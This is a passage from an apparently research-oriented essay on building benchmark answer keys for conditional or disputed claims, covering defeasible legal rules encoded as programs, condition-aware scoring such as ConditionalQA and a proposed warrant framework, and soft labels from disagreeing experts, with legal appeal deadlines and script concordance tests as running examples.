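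Flagging claims seems to be the best use for a middle label, provided that the flagging is done by people or by a program much better than AVeriTeC's original baseline. That system applied the conflict label whenever it found both supporting and refuting evidence. Even with the annotators' own evidence, only 10% of the claims it flagged deserved the label, barely better than flagging claims at random. It often treated background information as a refutation. The system dates from 2023 and current models would probably do better, but its rule would still miss a true statement that misleads by omission if none of the evidence contradicts it.

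A flag is more useful if it comes with a reason. Yi replaces the fact-checkers' ratings with six ways a claim can mislead, such as exaggeration or taking something out of context. Omission or selective presentation was the main problem in 17.6% of the 2,052 claims given one of these labels. The best of five models, Claude Fable 5, scored only 0.52 out of 1, averaged across categories, at identifying how a claim misleads. However, the models saw only a short description of each claim, not the evidence against it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a benchmark of misleading news previews, makes omissions easier to check by using the full article as the reference. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has its system write out the missing fact instead of choosing a category. For the appeal claim, that fact would be "60 days if the United States is a party", which is short enough to put in the key.

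## Writing the conditions and exceptions into the answer key

"60 days if the United States is a party" is a rule with its condition attached. Researchers in legal informatics, who represent law in forms a computer can process, have been writing down such rules since at least the early 1980s. On their view, the key should hold the default rule, the exceptions and the facts that trigger them, rather than a truth label for the appeal claim, so that a person or a program can work out the answer for any litigant.

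### Rules that apply "unless"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts a 1949 talk in which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that a claim to have a contract can fail even when the facts satisfy the standard definition of "contract". For example, an offer and an acceptance normally make a contract, but a court may refuse to enforce it if one side used threats. Philosophers call a conclusion defeasible if it holds on the facts known so far but may fail when another fact comes to light. Judges can't avoid defeasible conclusions, because they have to decide on whatever facts the two sides present.

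Standard logic has no room for this, since a new fact can never remove a conclusion that already follows from the old ones. Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980, does allow it. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, give its basic form as

a : b / c

which means that if a holds, and b is consistent with everything known, then c holds. For the appeal deadline, a is "a federal district court has entered a civil judgment", b is "no federal body or official is a party" and c is "the loser has 30 days to appeal". Nobody has to prove b. The default applies as long as nothing known contradicts b, and it stops applying once someone learns that the winner was the Department of Veterans Affairs.

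Default logic therefore gives 30 days to a litigant who hasn't said who her opponent was. A court can often reasonably do the equivalent. Luís Duarte d'Almeida argues that we can't understand the difference between a rule and an exception without looking at who has to prove what, according to *Allowing for Exceptions*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Usually, the claimant proves the elements of the general rule and the party resisting the claim raises the exception, according to Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, the documentation for a legal programming language called L4. If that party stays silent, the judge can proceed as if there were no exception. But a chatbot user doesn't have to prove anything, and she may not mention her opponent because she doesn't know that it matters.

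### A citizenship law as a program

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe an early attempt to turn a whole statute into rules of this kind. They translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into the form of logic behind the programming language Prolog. They chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and, when they began in 1983, had no case law to complicate it.

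Each rule in the program has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Under section 11, for example, citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right of abode in the UK became British citizens when the Act came into force, unless the next subsection excluded them. The program's rule lists the two requirements as conditions and adds the exception as a third, "not prevented by 11.2".

Prolog counts "not prevented" as true if every attempt to prove "prevented" fails. This is safe only under the closed-world assumption, that anything not known to be true is false. Sergot and colleagues found that it usually worked for exceptions, because the Act listed them. They also warned that it is "notoriously difficult in law to determine all the legal provisions" that could affect a case. If another law offers a route to citizenship, a program that encodes only this Act will wrongly classify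 people who qualify only by that route as non-citizens.

The assumption also failed in the Act's section on abandoned babies. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a British or settled parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program fails to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. It then treats "has no qualifying parent" as proved, which amounts to showing the contrary, and denies the baby citizenship, the opposite of what the section is meant to do. Sergot and colleagues avoided the problem by having the program ask about the parents' status only after the user has identified both of them.

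As Robert Kowalski, one of the six authors, later explained in *The Treatment*, the general difficulty is that the method adds "only if" to every rule, whether or not anyone intended it. An author who writes "a litigant has 60 days if a federal agency is a party" has in effect also written that a litigant does not have 60 days in any other case.

The program handles vague terms by returning qualified answers. The Act requires "good character" for some routes to citizenship without defining it, and the program doesn't define it either. It returns an answer such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." An answer key could treat "excusable neglect" the same way. The entry would identify the question a judge has to decide, without predicting the decision.

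### Priority, place and time

Merigoux and colleagues worked with lawyers to design Catala, a programming language whose programs follow the order of a statute. Users copy each paragraph of the law into the program and write the matching code underneath. The main example in the Catala paper is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their taxable income. A later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. In Catala, the $250,000 cap is the base case, and the $500,000 cap is an "exception" with its own conditions.

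To find the cap for a given taxpayer, the program checks all the exceptions. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value. If none applies, it uses the base case. If two apply and neither has priority over the other, the program stops and reports a conflict. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing such programs, gives the example of a 20% tax rate with separate exceptions for low-income households and large ones. A household that is both would cause a conflict unless someone had specified which exception takes priority. Catala's users can do this by writing exceptions to exceptions, which Merigoux and colleagues found do occur in real statutes, but rarely.

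A conflict report would help the author of an answer key by identifying a case that the written rules don't resolve. The author must then either find the law that sets the priority or mark the item as unsettled. Catala is also stricter than the nationality program about missing facts, because it aborts if it needs an input that nobody has supplied.

Keeping defaults and exceptions separate makes the encoding easier to audit. As Legalese points out, a reviewer of a single merged formula has to check both the transcription and a logical transformation, and errors are most likely to go unnoticed in the transformation. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the French government's family-benefits software when they encoded the same rules in Catala.

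The *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), from the technical standards body OASIS, defines a standard file format for sharing legal rules and distinguishes three strengths of rule. A strict rule always holds, a defeasible rule holds unless there is a reason against it, and a "defeater" can block a conclusion but can't establish one. A pending motion for a new trial works like a defeater, because it shows that the appeal deadline won't run from the original judgment but doesn't provide the new date.

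The format also has an "override" element for recording which of two rules takes precedence. Someone has to enter this by hand because no single principle decides every conflict. A specific rule usually overrides a general one, but a specific local council regulation doesn't override a general constitutional provision. The format can also record each rule's jurisdiction, the authority that made it and the dates on which it is valid, so these context fields don't have to be repeated in every question. If lawyers read a provision in incompatible ways, the file can hold each reading separately.

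### Computing the appeal deadline

Here is the appeal rule in plain pseudocode, with two defaults and one exception to each.

```
APPEAL DEADLINE in US federal civil cases
Law in force on 1 May 2026

length = 30 days                               [Rule 4(a)(1)(A)]
    exception: 60 days                         [Rule 4(a)(1)(B)]
        if the United States, a federal agency, or a federal
        officer or employee sued over official work is a party

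start = day the court enters judgment
    exception: day it enters its order on the motion  [Rule 4(a)(4)]
        if someone filed a timely motion for a new trial

deadline = start + length

For each exception:
    condition true    -> use the exception
    condition false   -> use the default
    condition unknown -> work out both answers; if they differ,
                         give both and ask for the missing fact
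```

Suppose the court entered judgment on 1 May 2026 and nobody has filed a motion since.

| Opponent | Federal party? | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | No | 30 days | 31 May |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Yes | 60 days | 30 June |
| Not stated | Unknown | 30 or 60 days | 31 May, or 30 June if a federal body or official is a party; ask who the parties were |

Under the closed-world assumption, the third row would be the same as the first.

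The pseudocode has separate variables for length and start because each exception changes only one of them. If both were exceptions to a single "deadline", they would conflict for a veteran who had asked for a new trial, even though Rule 4 clearly gives her 60 days from the order on her motion. The two conditions can each be true, false or unknown, so this one entry covers nine kinds of litigant, while a key made of narrow questions would need a separate item for each kind.

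The first result is also slightly wrong. 31 May 2026 is a Sunday, and Rule 26, on counting time, moves the deadline to Monday. The pseudocode doesn't make this adjustment because Rule 26 was deliberately left out.

### Scoring an answer together with its conditions

An answer key can state conditions in ordinary text instead of code. *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) contains 3,427 questions about British public policy, and its key lists, next to each answer, the passages that state its conditions. In one example, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get help with the funeral costs. The key answers "yes" on condition that she is arranging a funeral in the UK, and "no" with a passage about another close relative of the deceased as the condition. It doesn't list her relationship to the deceased as a condition because she has already mentioned it.

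Sun and colleagues collected questions in a way that addresses a weakness of narrow ones. The question writers saw only a table of contents and an overview of the policy, so they left out relevant facts and included irrelevant ones, much as real users do. Other workers then read the whole document and marked the answers and conditions. Sun and colleagues considered rewriting each question until it had one answer, but judged this impractical because there were too many conditions. They also made 325 extra questions by moving one condition into the user's story, which tests whether a system detects that the answer has changed.

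The score for an answer is the match on the answer multiplied by the match on its conditions:

score = answer match × F1(conditions)

The answer match is 1 or 0. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's conditions that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's conditions that the system found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the key has "yes" with two conditions. A system that answers "yes" with both conditions scores 1. If it gives only one of them, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so it scores 0.67. "Yes" with no conditions scores 0, as does "no" with the right conditions. If a system gives both "yes" and "no" when the key has only one of them, its score is multiplied by about 0.37.

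Systems in Sun and colleagues' tests got their best overall scores by never giving any conditions, even though this penalty for oversimplification seems right for partial truths. Only 803 of the questions, or 23%, have conditional answers. On the rest, adding an unnecessary condition reduces a correct answer's score to zero. The best system gave the right answer to 45.2% of the conditional questions but scored only 4.7% on them once conditions counted. It scored above zero only because some of these questions also have unconditional answers.

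The systems date from 2021, and current ones would do far better. But a system that is poor at telling when a condition is needed can still score higher overall by leaving conditions out. When Sun and colleagues made one system more willing to give conditions, its score on the conditional questions rose from 3.1% to 5.9%, but its overall score fell sharply. A benchmark that mixes partial truths with plain ones should therefore report scores on the partial truths separately.

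Human annotators also struggled with the conditions. On the conditional questions in a sample of 80, their accuracy fell from 74.7% to 48.3% when they had to select the right conditions as well as the answer. They had little training, so experts might do better, but the gap suggests that some of the key's condition lists are debatable. Each list is also a flat set of passages, with no way to mark whether a user must meet all of the conditions or just one.

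Researchers still use ConditionalQA. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses it and HotpotQA, a general dataset with no category for conditional answers, to test a question-answering system that builds a graph of the facts in a document. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a more ambitious successor, the warrant record, for legal questions.

### The warrant framework

Taranukhin and Shwartz want to grade free-text legal answers claim by claim. They define a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, the authority a offered for it and the legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the type of user. A claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal status that the response gives it. A dissenting opinion, for example, can't support a claim about what the law requires. An unqualified answer of "30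 days" has no warrant for the Veterans Affairs litigant, because Rule 4(a)(1)(A) doesn't apply to her case.

Graders check only "consequential" claims, those that could change what the user does. A specific deadline counts, but "deadlines vary, so check your local rules" normally doesn't, so a response can't improve its record much by adding empty hedges. The graders extract these claims, link each to its source, check the source against a frozen copy of the law and choose one of seven support labels. The examples below apply the labels to appeals.

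| Support label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The source contains the claim, and the case meets its conditions | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), for "60 days" in a case against Veterans Affairs |
| Inferential | The claim follows through a definition, cross-reference or exception | Rules 4 and 26 together, for "your last day is Monday, 1 June" |
| Partial | The source supports only a narrower claim | Rule 4(a)(1)(A), for "30 days" in the Veterans Affairs case |
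| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), for "suing an agency doesn't affect the deadline" |
| No address | The source is on topic but silent on the claim | A court leaflet about appeals that gives no deadline |
| Out of scope | The source doesn't apply because of place, date, court, stage or status | A California state rule, for a federal appeal |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none resolves the point | In 2008, "60 days" nationwide for private fraud suits like Eisenstein's |

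The record holds the source and the context as well as the label "partial", so a reader can find the condition that the claim left out. The label alone would be no more informative than "half true".

A response can contain only supported claims and still be useless, so Taranukhin and Shwartz score its behaviour separately. The key lists one or more of six acts that a good response would perform: answer, narrow the claim to what the law supports, ask for a missing fact, warn about a likely mistake, abstain, or correct a false premise. They then use F1 to measure the overlap between the listed acts and those the system performed.

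For example, suppose a tenant asks how many days he has to file a claim about broken heating but doesn't say where he lives. The key might list "answer" (explain the usual steps), "narrow", "ask" and "warn". If a system explains the steps and asks for the location, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. A system that replies "You have 30 days" performs one of the four acts, "answer", so it still gets an F1 of 0.4.

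That 0.4 is why the framework also has vetoes. On a high-risk question, a response scores zero for its behaviour if it presents an unsupported deadline, eligibility rule or similar claim as settled law. The framework also caps the score of a response that asks a good question but overclaims, and of one that refuses everything when a narrower answer was available. The benchmark's builders must publish the vetoes in advance so that they can't adjust them after seeing the results.

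Taranukhin and Shwartz also weight errors by the harm they could do. They divide the total weight of a response's unsupported claims by the total weight of all its consequential claims. If a response makes three correct background claims with a weight of 1 each and one wrong claim about a deadline with a weight of 5, its error is 5/8, or about 63%, instead of the unweighted 25%. This measure covers only the claims a system makes, so the score for behaviour has to detect unnecessary refusals.

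### A pilot on 18 hand-written answers

The published evidence for the framework is a pilot with six prompts, which Taranukhin and Shwartz designed to be difficult. Two are versions of the appeal question, one with a federal opponent and one with a private opponent. The other four are about a Supreme Court dissent that never happened, the overruled abortion test, a bankruptcy deadline and the tenant with no heating. For each prompt, they wrote three answers themselves: the default rule stated flatly, a broad refusal, and a narrowed answer with its conditions. They extracted 42 claim-authority pairs from these 18 answers. They didn't test any deployed system.

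Counting the labels in their appendix by answer gives the following:

| Type of answer | Source exists and is on topic | Claims have warrant | Behaviour is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat default rule | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Broad refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Narrowed answer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Checking only that citations are real and relevant would not distinguish between these answers. The only unqualified answer that passed was "30 days" for the litigant who lost to a private company, so the framework doesn't penalise short answers when the default applies. The six refusals show why warrant alone isn't enough.

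Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge that the pattern reflects how they wrote the answers, so it shows that the measures can diverge but not how often they do in practice. It also doesn't show that lawyers would agree on the seven support labels. The appendix uses a simpler scale of pass, partial and fail, and gives no figures for agreement between annotators. The "partial" support label for the answer that the old abortion test still applies looks debatable, because the paper's own example of "contradiction" is a standard that current law rejects.

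Taranukhin and Shwartz specify what would count against their approach. The extra work is harder to justify if warrant scores rarely change how real systems rank, or what graders conclude about their faults, compared with existing measures of citation and relevance. Their proposed next step uses 20 to 50 prompts with outputs from several public systems.

### Cost, contested law and exceptions nobody listed

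The extra work would be considerable. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 expert hours, allowing 10 to 20 minutes per prompt for a first annotator to mark claims and sources and another 20 to 40 for legal review. They expect a release of this size to contain 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claims and authorities, which leaves about five minutes for each pair. That seems optimistic for claims that are harder to check than a filing deadline, and they accept that difficult items may take longer. They compare their estimate with LegalHalBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal questions that needed more than 200 hours of professional review.

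More importantly, the support labels apply to claims that a particular system made, so every new system produces new claims to label. A language model can propose the labels, but Taranukhin and Shwartz want experts to confirm them for high-risk claims. Encoding the law itself doesn't have to be repeated for each system. Merigoux and colleagues describe the work as labour-intensive and recommend pairing a legal expert with a programmer, but the finished program can compute answers for any number of cases. A sensible compromise would be to encode the rules that many items share, such as filing deadlines, and use the results to check the specific numbers in a response.

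Another objection is that law is too contested for such an answer key. *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* argues that many legal tasks, including answering legal questions, may have no single accepted ground truth. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that this is a reason to label the disagreement. A system should get credit for identifying a conflict and lose marks for presenting one side as settled. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a similar approach in software, s(LAW), which returns several answers depending on how a reader resolves an ambiguity. In 2008, a key could have listed two readings of "party" in Rule 4, marking the 60-day reading as valid in the Seventh Circuit and the 30-day reading as valid in the Second.

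This reply works for disputes that lawyers have already documented. It also improves on a disputed "true" or "false" because the entry shows which word the courts disagree about. However, someone still has to decide whether a point is unsettled, and experts can disagree about that too.

Open-ended exceptions are a more serious problem, because no author can list everything that might defeat a rule. Even marking the exceptions that are written down takes care. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) reports that law students reached an alpha of only 0.61 on exception text before revising their work. An incomplete list can also penalise a better answer. Under ConditionalQA's formula, a system loses precision if it names a genuine condition that is missing from the key. The warrant framework reduces this risk because graders check whatever authority the system cites,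 but Taranukhin and Shwartz recognise that a grader may wrongly fail a claim if its source is missing from the frozen copy of the law.

The best remedy is probably to limit the list's stated scope. An entry can be marked complete "for Rule 4, as of 1 May 2026" rather than for every law that might matter, and a response that cites an unlisted exception can go to a reviewer instead of losing marks automatically. In the pseudocode above, a reviewer would then discover Rule 26 and could add it without changing the existing lines.

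### From statutes to contraindications

All of these schemes were made for law or public policy, so whether they carry over to medicine is largely open to debate, though their basic structure does fit. In LegalRuleML's terms, a penicillin allergy is a defeater for the claim about amoxicillin and strep throat, since it rules out amoxicillin without establishing which drug to use instead. Medicine also has exceptions to exceptions. If a pregnant woman with syphilis is allergic to penicillin, doctors normally desensitise her and then give her penicillin, because no other treatment is proven to protect the baby.

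Treating "not shown" as "false" is more dangerous in medicine than in a courtroom. A medical record with no allergy listed may mean that the patient has none, or that nobody asked. An answer key for medical questions therefore needs the third value, "unknown", for every condition that could cause serious harm, and it should give credit to answers that ask about that condition.

Many contraindications are also matters of degree. A kidney problem may call for a lower dose, closer monitoring or a different drug, depending on how severe it is and how badly the patient needs treatment. Where a guideline gives numerical thresholds, an author can write them into the rule, much as Catala handles tax brackets. Where doctors must weigh one risk against another, the entry can list the relevant facts but can't compute the answer. Security may be easier here, since software vendors already publish machine-readable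 statements about whether a flaw is exploitable in a particular product.

Authority is the part of the warrant framework that would need the most change for medicine. A court can usually rank a statute above a regulation, or a Supreme Court decision above a district court's. But two medical societies can issue conflicting guidelines with neither outranking the other, and a new trial can undermine both without formally repealing either. Taranukhin and Shwartz already expect builders to define sources and their status separately for each legal system. A medical version would have to replace binding force with the quality of the evidence and how closely the people studied resemble the patient, and experts often disagree about both.

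## Keeping the spread of expert answers

If two medical societies issue conflicting guidelines, an author who wants one answer per question has to choose between them. Many researchers who study annotation would keep both answers. They argue that a single label loses information when competent people disagree, so the answer key should include every annotator's answer.

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made an early version of this argument in 2015, when they questioned whether labels from crowds of online workers have a single truth behind them. Basile and colleagues asked dataset builders in 2021 to release each annotator's labels, and Federico Cabitza and colleagues set out the general position in 2023 under the name "perspectivism". Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be right. She cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found plausible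 variation in at least 20% of their data.

Besides percentages, Plank wants builders to publish details such as the annotators' backgrounds, the time they took and, where possible, how sure they were and their reasons in their own words. She concedes that separating errors from real variation remains an open problem. She also points out that most papers proposing new ways to learn from variation still test their systems against a single label.

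*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 120 works on annotator disagreement and describes a shift in how researchers model it. Older methods assume that each item has one hidden true label and estimate how often each annotator gets it wrong. A lawyer would look unreliable under these methods if her work suing federal agencies led her to keep disagreeing with colleagues who don't do that work. Newer methods predict the answers of each annotator or group of annotators, or the whole distribution of answers. Few of them model how ambiguous the item is.

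Much of this research concerns subjective tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic. How offensive a comment is may depend entirely on how different readers take it, so recording their reactions is close to recording the truth. An appeal deadline, however, doesn't depend on what experts think it is. The case for keeping the spread of answers is therefore strongest for vague thresholds and unsettled claims, and weaker for claims that a missing fact would settle.

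### Scoring a 7–3 split

Suppose a benchmark builder describes a lawyer's calendar mistake to ten experts and asks whether it counts as "excusable neglect" under Rule 4. Seven say yes and three say no. The soft label is 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". To grade a system against this label, the builder also needs a distribution from the system, for example the probability it gives to each answer.

Write p for the experts' share for an answer and q for the system's. Three common ways to compare them are:

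cross-entropy = −Σ p × log₂ q

Jensen–Shannon score = 1 − ½ [Σ p × log₂(p/m) + Σ q × log₂(q/m)], where m = (p + q)/2

soft accuracy = Σ min(p, q)

Each sum runs over the possible answers. Cross-entropy is large when the system gives a low probability to an answer that many experts chose. The Jensen–Shannon score measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. Soft accuracy adds up the overlap between the two distributions. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a category to some degree. Here the item belongs to "yes" to degree 0.7 and to "no" to degree 0.3.

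If a system answers "99% yes", for example, the overlap is 0.7 on "yes" and 0.01 on "no", for a soft accuracy of 0.71. Four possible answers compare as follows:

| System's answer | Agrees with majority? | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Jensen–Shannon score | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% yes | Yes | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% yes | Tie | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 99% yes | Yes | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
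| 30% yes | No | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

A majority-vote key scores "70% yes" and "99% yes" the same, while all three soft measures score "70% yes" better. The soft measures differ in which mistake they penalize most. Cross-entropy and the Jensen–Shannon score penalize near-certainty more than a reversed split, while soft accuracy penalizes the reversed split more. Cross-entropy is the strictest measure for catching oversimplification, and a system that answers "100% yes" gets an infinitely bad score. However, its raw scores aren't comparable between items, because a perfect prediction scores 0.88 here but would score 0 on a unanimous item.

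The Jensen–Shannon scores are bunched near the top, and even the upside-down answer gets 0.88. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy never exceeds the Jensen–Shannon score, and they warn that the Jensen–Shannon score can make a poor prediction look nearly perfect. Soft accuracy is also easier to explain, since 0.71 means the system got 71% of the experts' distribution right.

### Which methods and metrics work best

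Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 ways of training a classifier on six datasets with several labels per item. The two simplest ways of keeping the spread did best overall. One, repeated labelling, treats every annotator's answer as a separate training example. The other trains the classifier to reproduce the soft label. Each beat training on the majority vote in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. At least one was among the top methods in about 90% of the combinations, and they usually matched or beat classifiers trained directly on the evaluation metric.

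When methods that keep the spread of answers lost to majority voting, it was mostly on metrics that count only the top answer. Repeated labelling can also take a lot of computation. One of the datasets has 100 labels per item, which makes the training set 100 times larger.

The researchers also checked the metrics against lawyers' judgement, using a private dataset of about 11,000 requests for help sent to an Australian legal charity. On average, 5.5 practising lawyers read each request and marked which of 33 areas of law applied. Agreement was modest, with an alpha of 0.454. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to the lawyers' different specialisms and experience. They treat all the readings as valid because the lawyers are experts, which is generous given that experts also make mistakes.

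For the check, 18 lawyers compared the outputs of differently trained systems in pairs and chose the more accurate one, making about 1,200 judgements in all. A good metric should favour the same training methods as the lawyers. The correlations were:

| Metric | RoBERTa (a small model) | LLaMA 3 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft F1 (soft accuracy for items with several labels) | 0.80 | 0.34 |
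| Jensen–Shannon score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that the two soft metrics are among the best available and recommend reporting both. The evidence for this is limited. With RoBERTa, ordinary F1 did almost as well as soft F1 and better than the Jensen–Shannon score. With LLaMA, none of the correlations was statistically significant, and each rests on only 13 training methods. The lawyers ranked soft-label training first among the LLaMA systems, but they put majority voting fourth and repeated labelling eighth. Kurniawan and colleagues urge caution because the check used a single dataset. It also tested classifiers far smaller than today's leading models, so it supports soft metrics for labelling tasks but doesn't show how well they would grade a chatbot's advice.

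### The script concordance test

Medical educators had been grading people against panels of experts who disagreed long before this. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short, deliberately incomplete case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns one new fact. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013), a guide for test writers, gives the example of a 58-year-old woman with bouts of vertigo. A doctor suspects benign positional vertigo, then finds that the episodes last 30 minutes. The examinee rates how this finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, on a scale from −2 (ruled out, or almost) through 0 (no more or less likely) to +2 (certain, or almost).

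A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions independently, and their votes become the key:

credit = votes for the chosen answer / votes for the most common answer

If ten panellists split 6–3–1 between three answers, those answers score 1, 0.5 and 0.17, and any other answer scores 0. Lubarsky and colleagues justify the partial credit by arguing that a minority reading may still be clinically valuable.

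Unlike a soft label, this scoring rule doesn't require the examinee to recognize that the experts disagreed. On the 7–3 item above, a flat "yes" would earn the full point and a flat "no" would earn 3/7, or 0.43. The rule gives partial credit to people who side with a minority, but it doesn't discourage overconfidence in the majority view.

The test's designers also remove some of the most disputed questions. Lubarsky and colleagues recommend questions on which the answers cluster around one answer, and treat an even spread as a sign that the question is too ambiguous. In published studies, reviews of this kind removed about a quarter of the questions on average.

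### Language models take the test

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten language models. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians.

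Models tuned for step-by-step reasoning chose the extreme answers too often. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that about 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant detail and that models treated such details as significant 90% of the time. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, found that the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, although it usually did better on other medical benchmarks. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the scores are weak evidence of current ability. The study is still useful as a test of the scoring method, which was already in dispute.

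Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, concluded that nobody should recommend scoring these tests by pooled expert votes. One of their objections is that the scoring key is logically inconsistent. Suppose that, in the 6–3–1 split, six panellists think the new fact makes the diagnosis more likely, three think it makes it less likely and one sees no effect. An examinee who answers "less likely", contradicting the majority, earns 0.5, while one who cautiously answers "no effect" earns 0.17.

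They also found that the scoring rewards avoiding extreme answers, because points at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than points near the middle. Their reanalysis of an existing test showed that examinees could raise their scores drastically by never choosing an extreme answer, and that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most people who took the test properly.

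Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, who support the test, replied in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (2018) that the reanalysed test had a panel of only eight. They repeated the exercise on three tests with panels of 16 to 42. On these, answering 0 throughout scored between 52% and 53%, below the examinees' mean scores of 59% to 68%. But it scored far better than random guessing, and on one test it narrowly beat the average medical student. Lubarsky and colleagues accept that this is a significant threat to the test's validity.

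Their remedy is to limit the number of questions on which 0 is the panel's favourite answer. On the test where answering 0 to every question worked best, reducing these questions to less than 7% of the total lowered that strategy's score to more than two standard deviations below the mean. However, these are the questions that test whether a doctor can recognise an irrelevant fact, and McCoy's most striking result depends on irrelevant facts.

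The dispute also affects how to read the models' scores. If extreme answers earn less credit on average, a model that favours them will lose marks partly because of the scale. The finding about irrelevant details is less affected, since it is based on how often models changed their answers when the clinicians didn't.

### Seven of ten experts and seven of ten states

The main objection to keeping the spread for partial truths is that the same numbers can mean different things. Suppose seven of ten lawyers think a lease clause is enforceable in Ohio. Suppose also that the law clearly allows another clause in seven of ten states and clearly forbids it in the other three. Both claims get a soft label of 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", and a system that answers "70% yes" gets a perfect score on both.

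The Ohio figure reflects doubt about a single answer, while the ten-state figure reflects known answers that vary by state, so tenants need different advice in the two situations. The tenant in Ohio should be told that the clause is probably enforceable, but that lawyers disagree, and why. The tenant asking about the other clause should be told that it depends on the state. Once she names the state, the answer is yes or no, and "70% yes" is a bad answer in all ten.

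The difference shows up in how the variance divides. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the labels is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both clauses. It has two parts:

total variance = variance between cases + average variance within cases

For the ten-state clause, all of the 0.21 variance lies between cases, because lawyers agree about each state. The Ohio clause has only one case, so all of its 0.21 lies within that case. A soft label preserves the total variance but not how much lies between cases and how much within them. To recover that split, a builder has to name the cases and ask several experts about each one.

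Researchers in remote sensing devised soft accuracy measures for satellite images, in which a single patch can be a known mixture, such as 70% land and 30% water. Kurniawan and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to people's judgements. The calculation still works, but it doesn't distinguish a mixture from a disagreement between people.

The two kinds of spread also get mixed up during labelling. In *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) asked ten Argentine gastroenterologists to answer 15 cases again, nine months after they had served on a scoring panel, and to explain their answers. The experts often answered with their own workplace in mind, including what was available there. Some of the apparent disagreement about a patient in the scoring key therefore came from differences between their workplaces.

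Other parts of the spread had different causes. In 36% of the answers, the expert would have collected more information before considering the proposed action. The experts also agreed only weakly with their own earlier answers (kappa 0.33), and they changed their minds in 20% of instances after reading their colleagues' reasoning. A soft label would combine all of these effects into one set of percentages.

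The 30-day appeal claim from earlier has the same problem. Two commercial lawyers marked it true and an agency specialist marked it false, so the soft label is 0.67 true and 0.33 false. That split mostly reflects whom the builder hired, not the chance that 30 days is right for any particular litigant or the share of litigants who face a private opponent. A panel of only agency specialists might have produced a label close to "false".

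Plank's request for individual labels and reasons goes some way towards solving this. Suppose the builder also asks each lawyer what kind of case they had in mind:

| Lawyer | Label | Opponent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| A | True | Private company |
| B | True | Private company |
| C | False | Federal agency |

The disagreement disappears when the answers are sorted by opponent, and the opponent becomes a context field. If lawyers still disagree after the builder has specified the case, a soft label for that case is much easier to interpret. The builder could not have sorted the answers from the percentages alone, so a builder who wants to keep the spread should store the individual answers and their assumptions, and calculate the soft label last.

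### Small panels and shared mistakes

Measuring the spread also takes many experts. If seven out of ten say yes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share among all similar experts runs from about 40% to 89%. With 70 out of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 78%, but few projects can afford to hire 100 lawyers. In the study by Kurniawan and colleagues, the one dataset with 100 labels per item used crowd workers, while the four with expert labels averaged between three and six labels per item.

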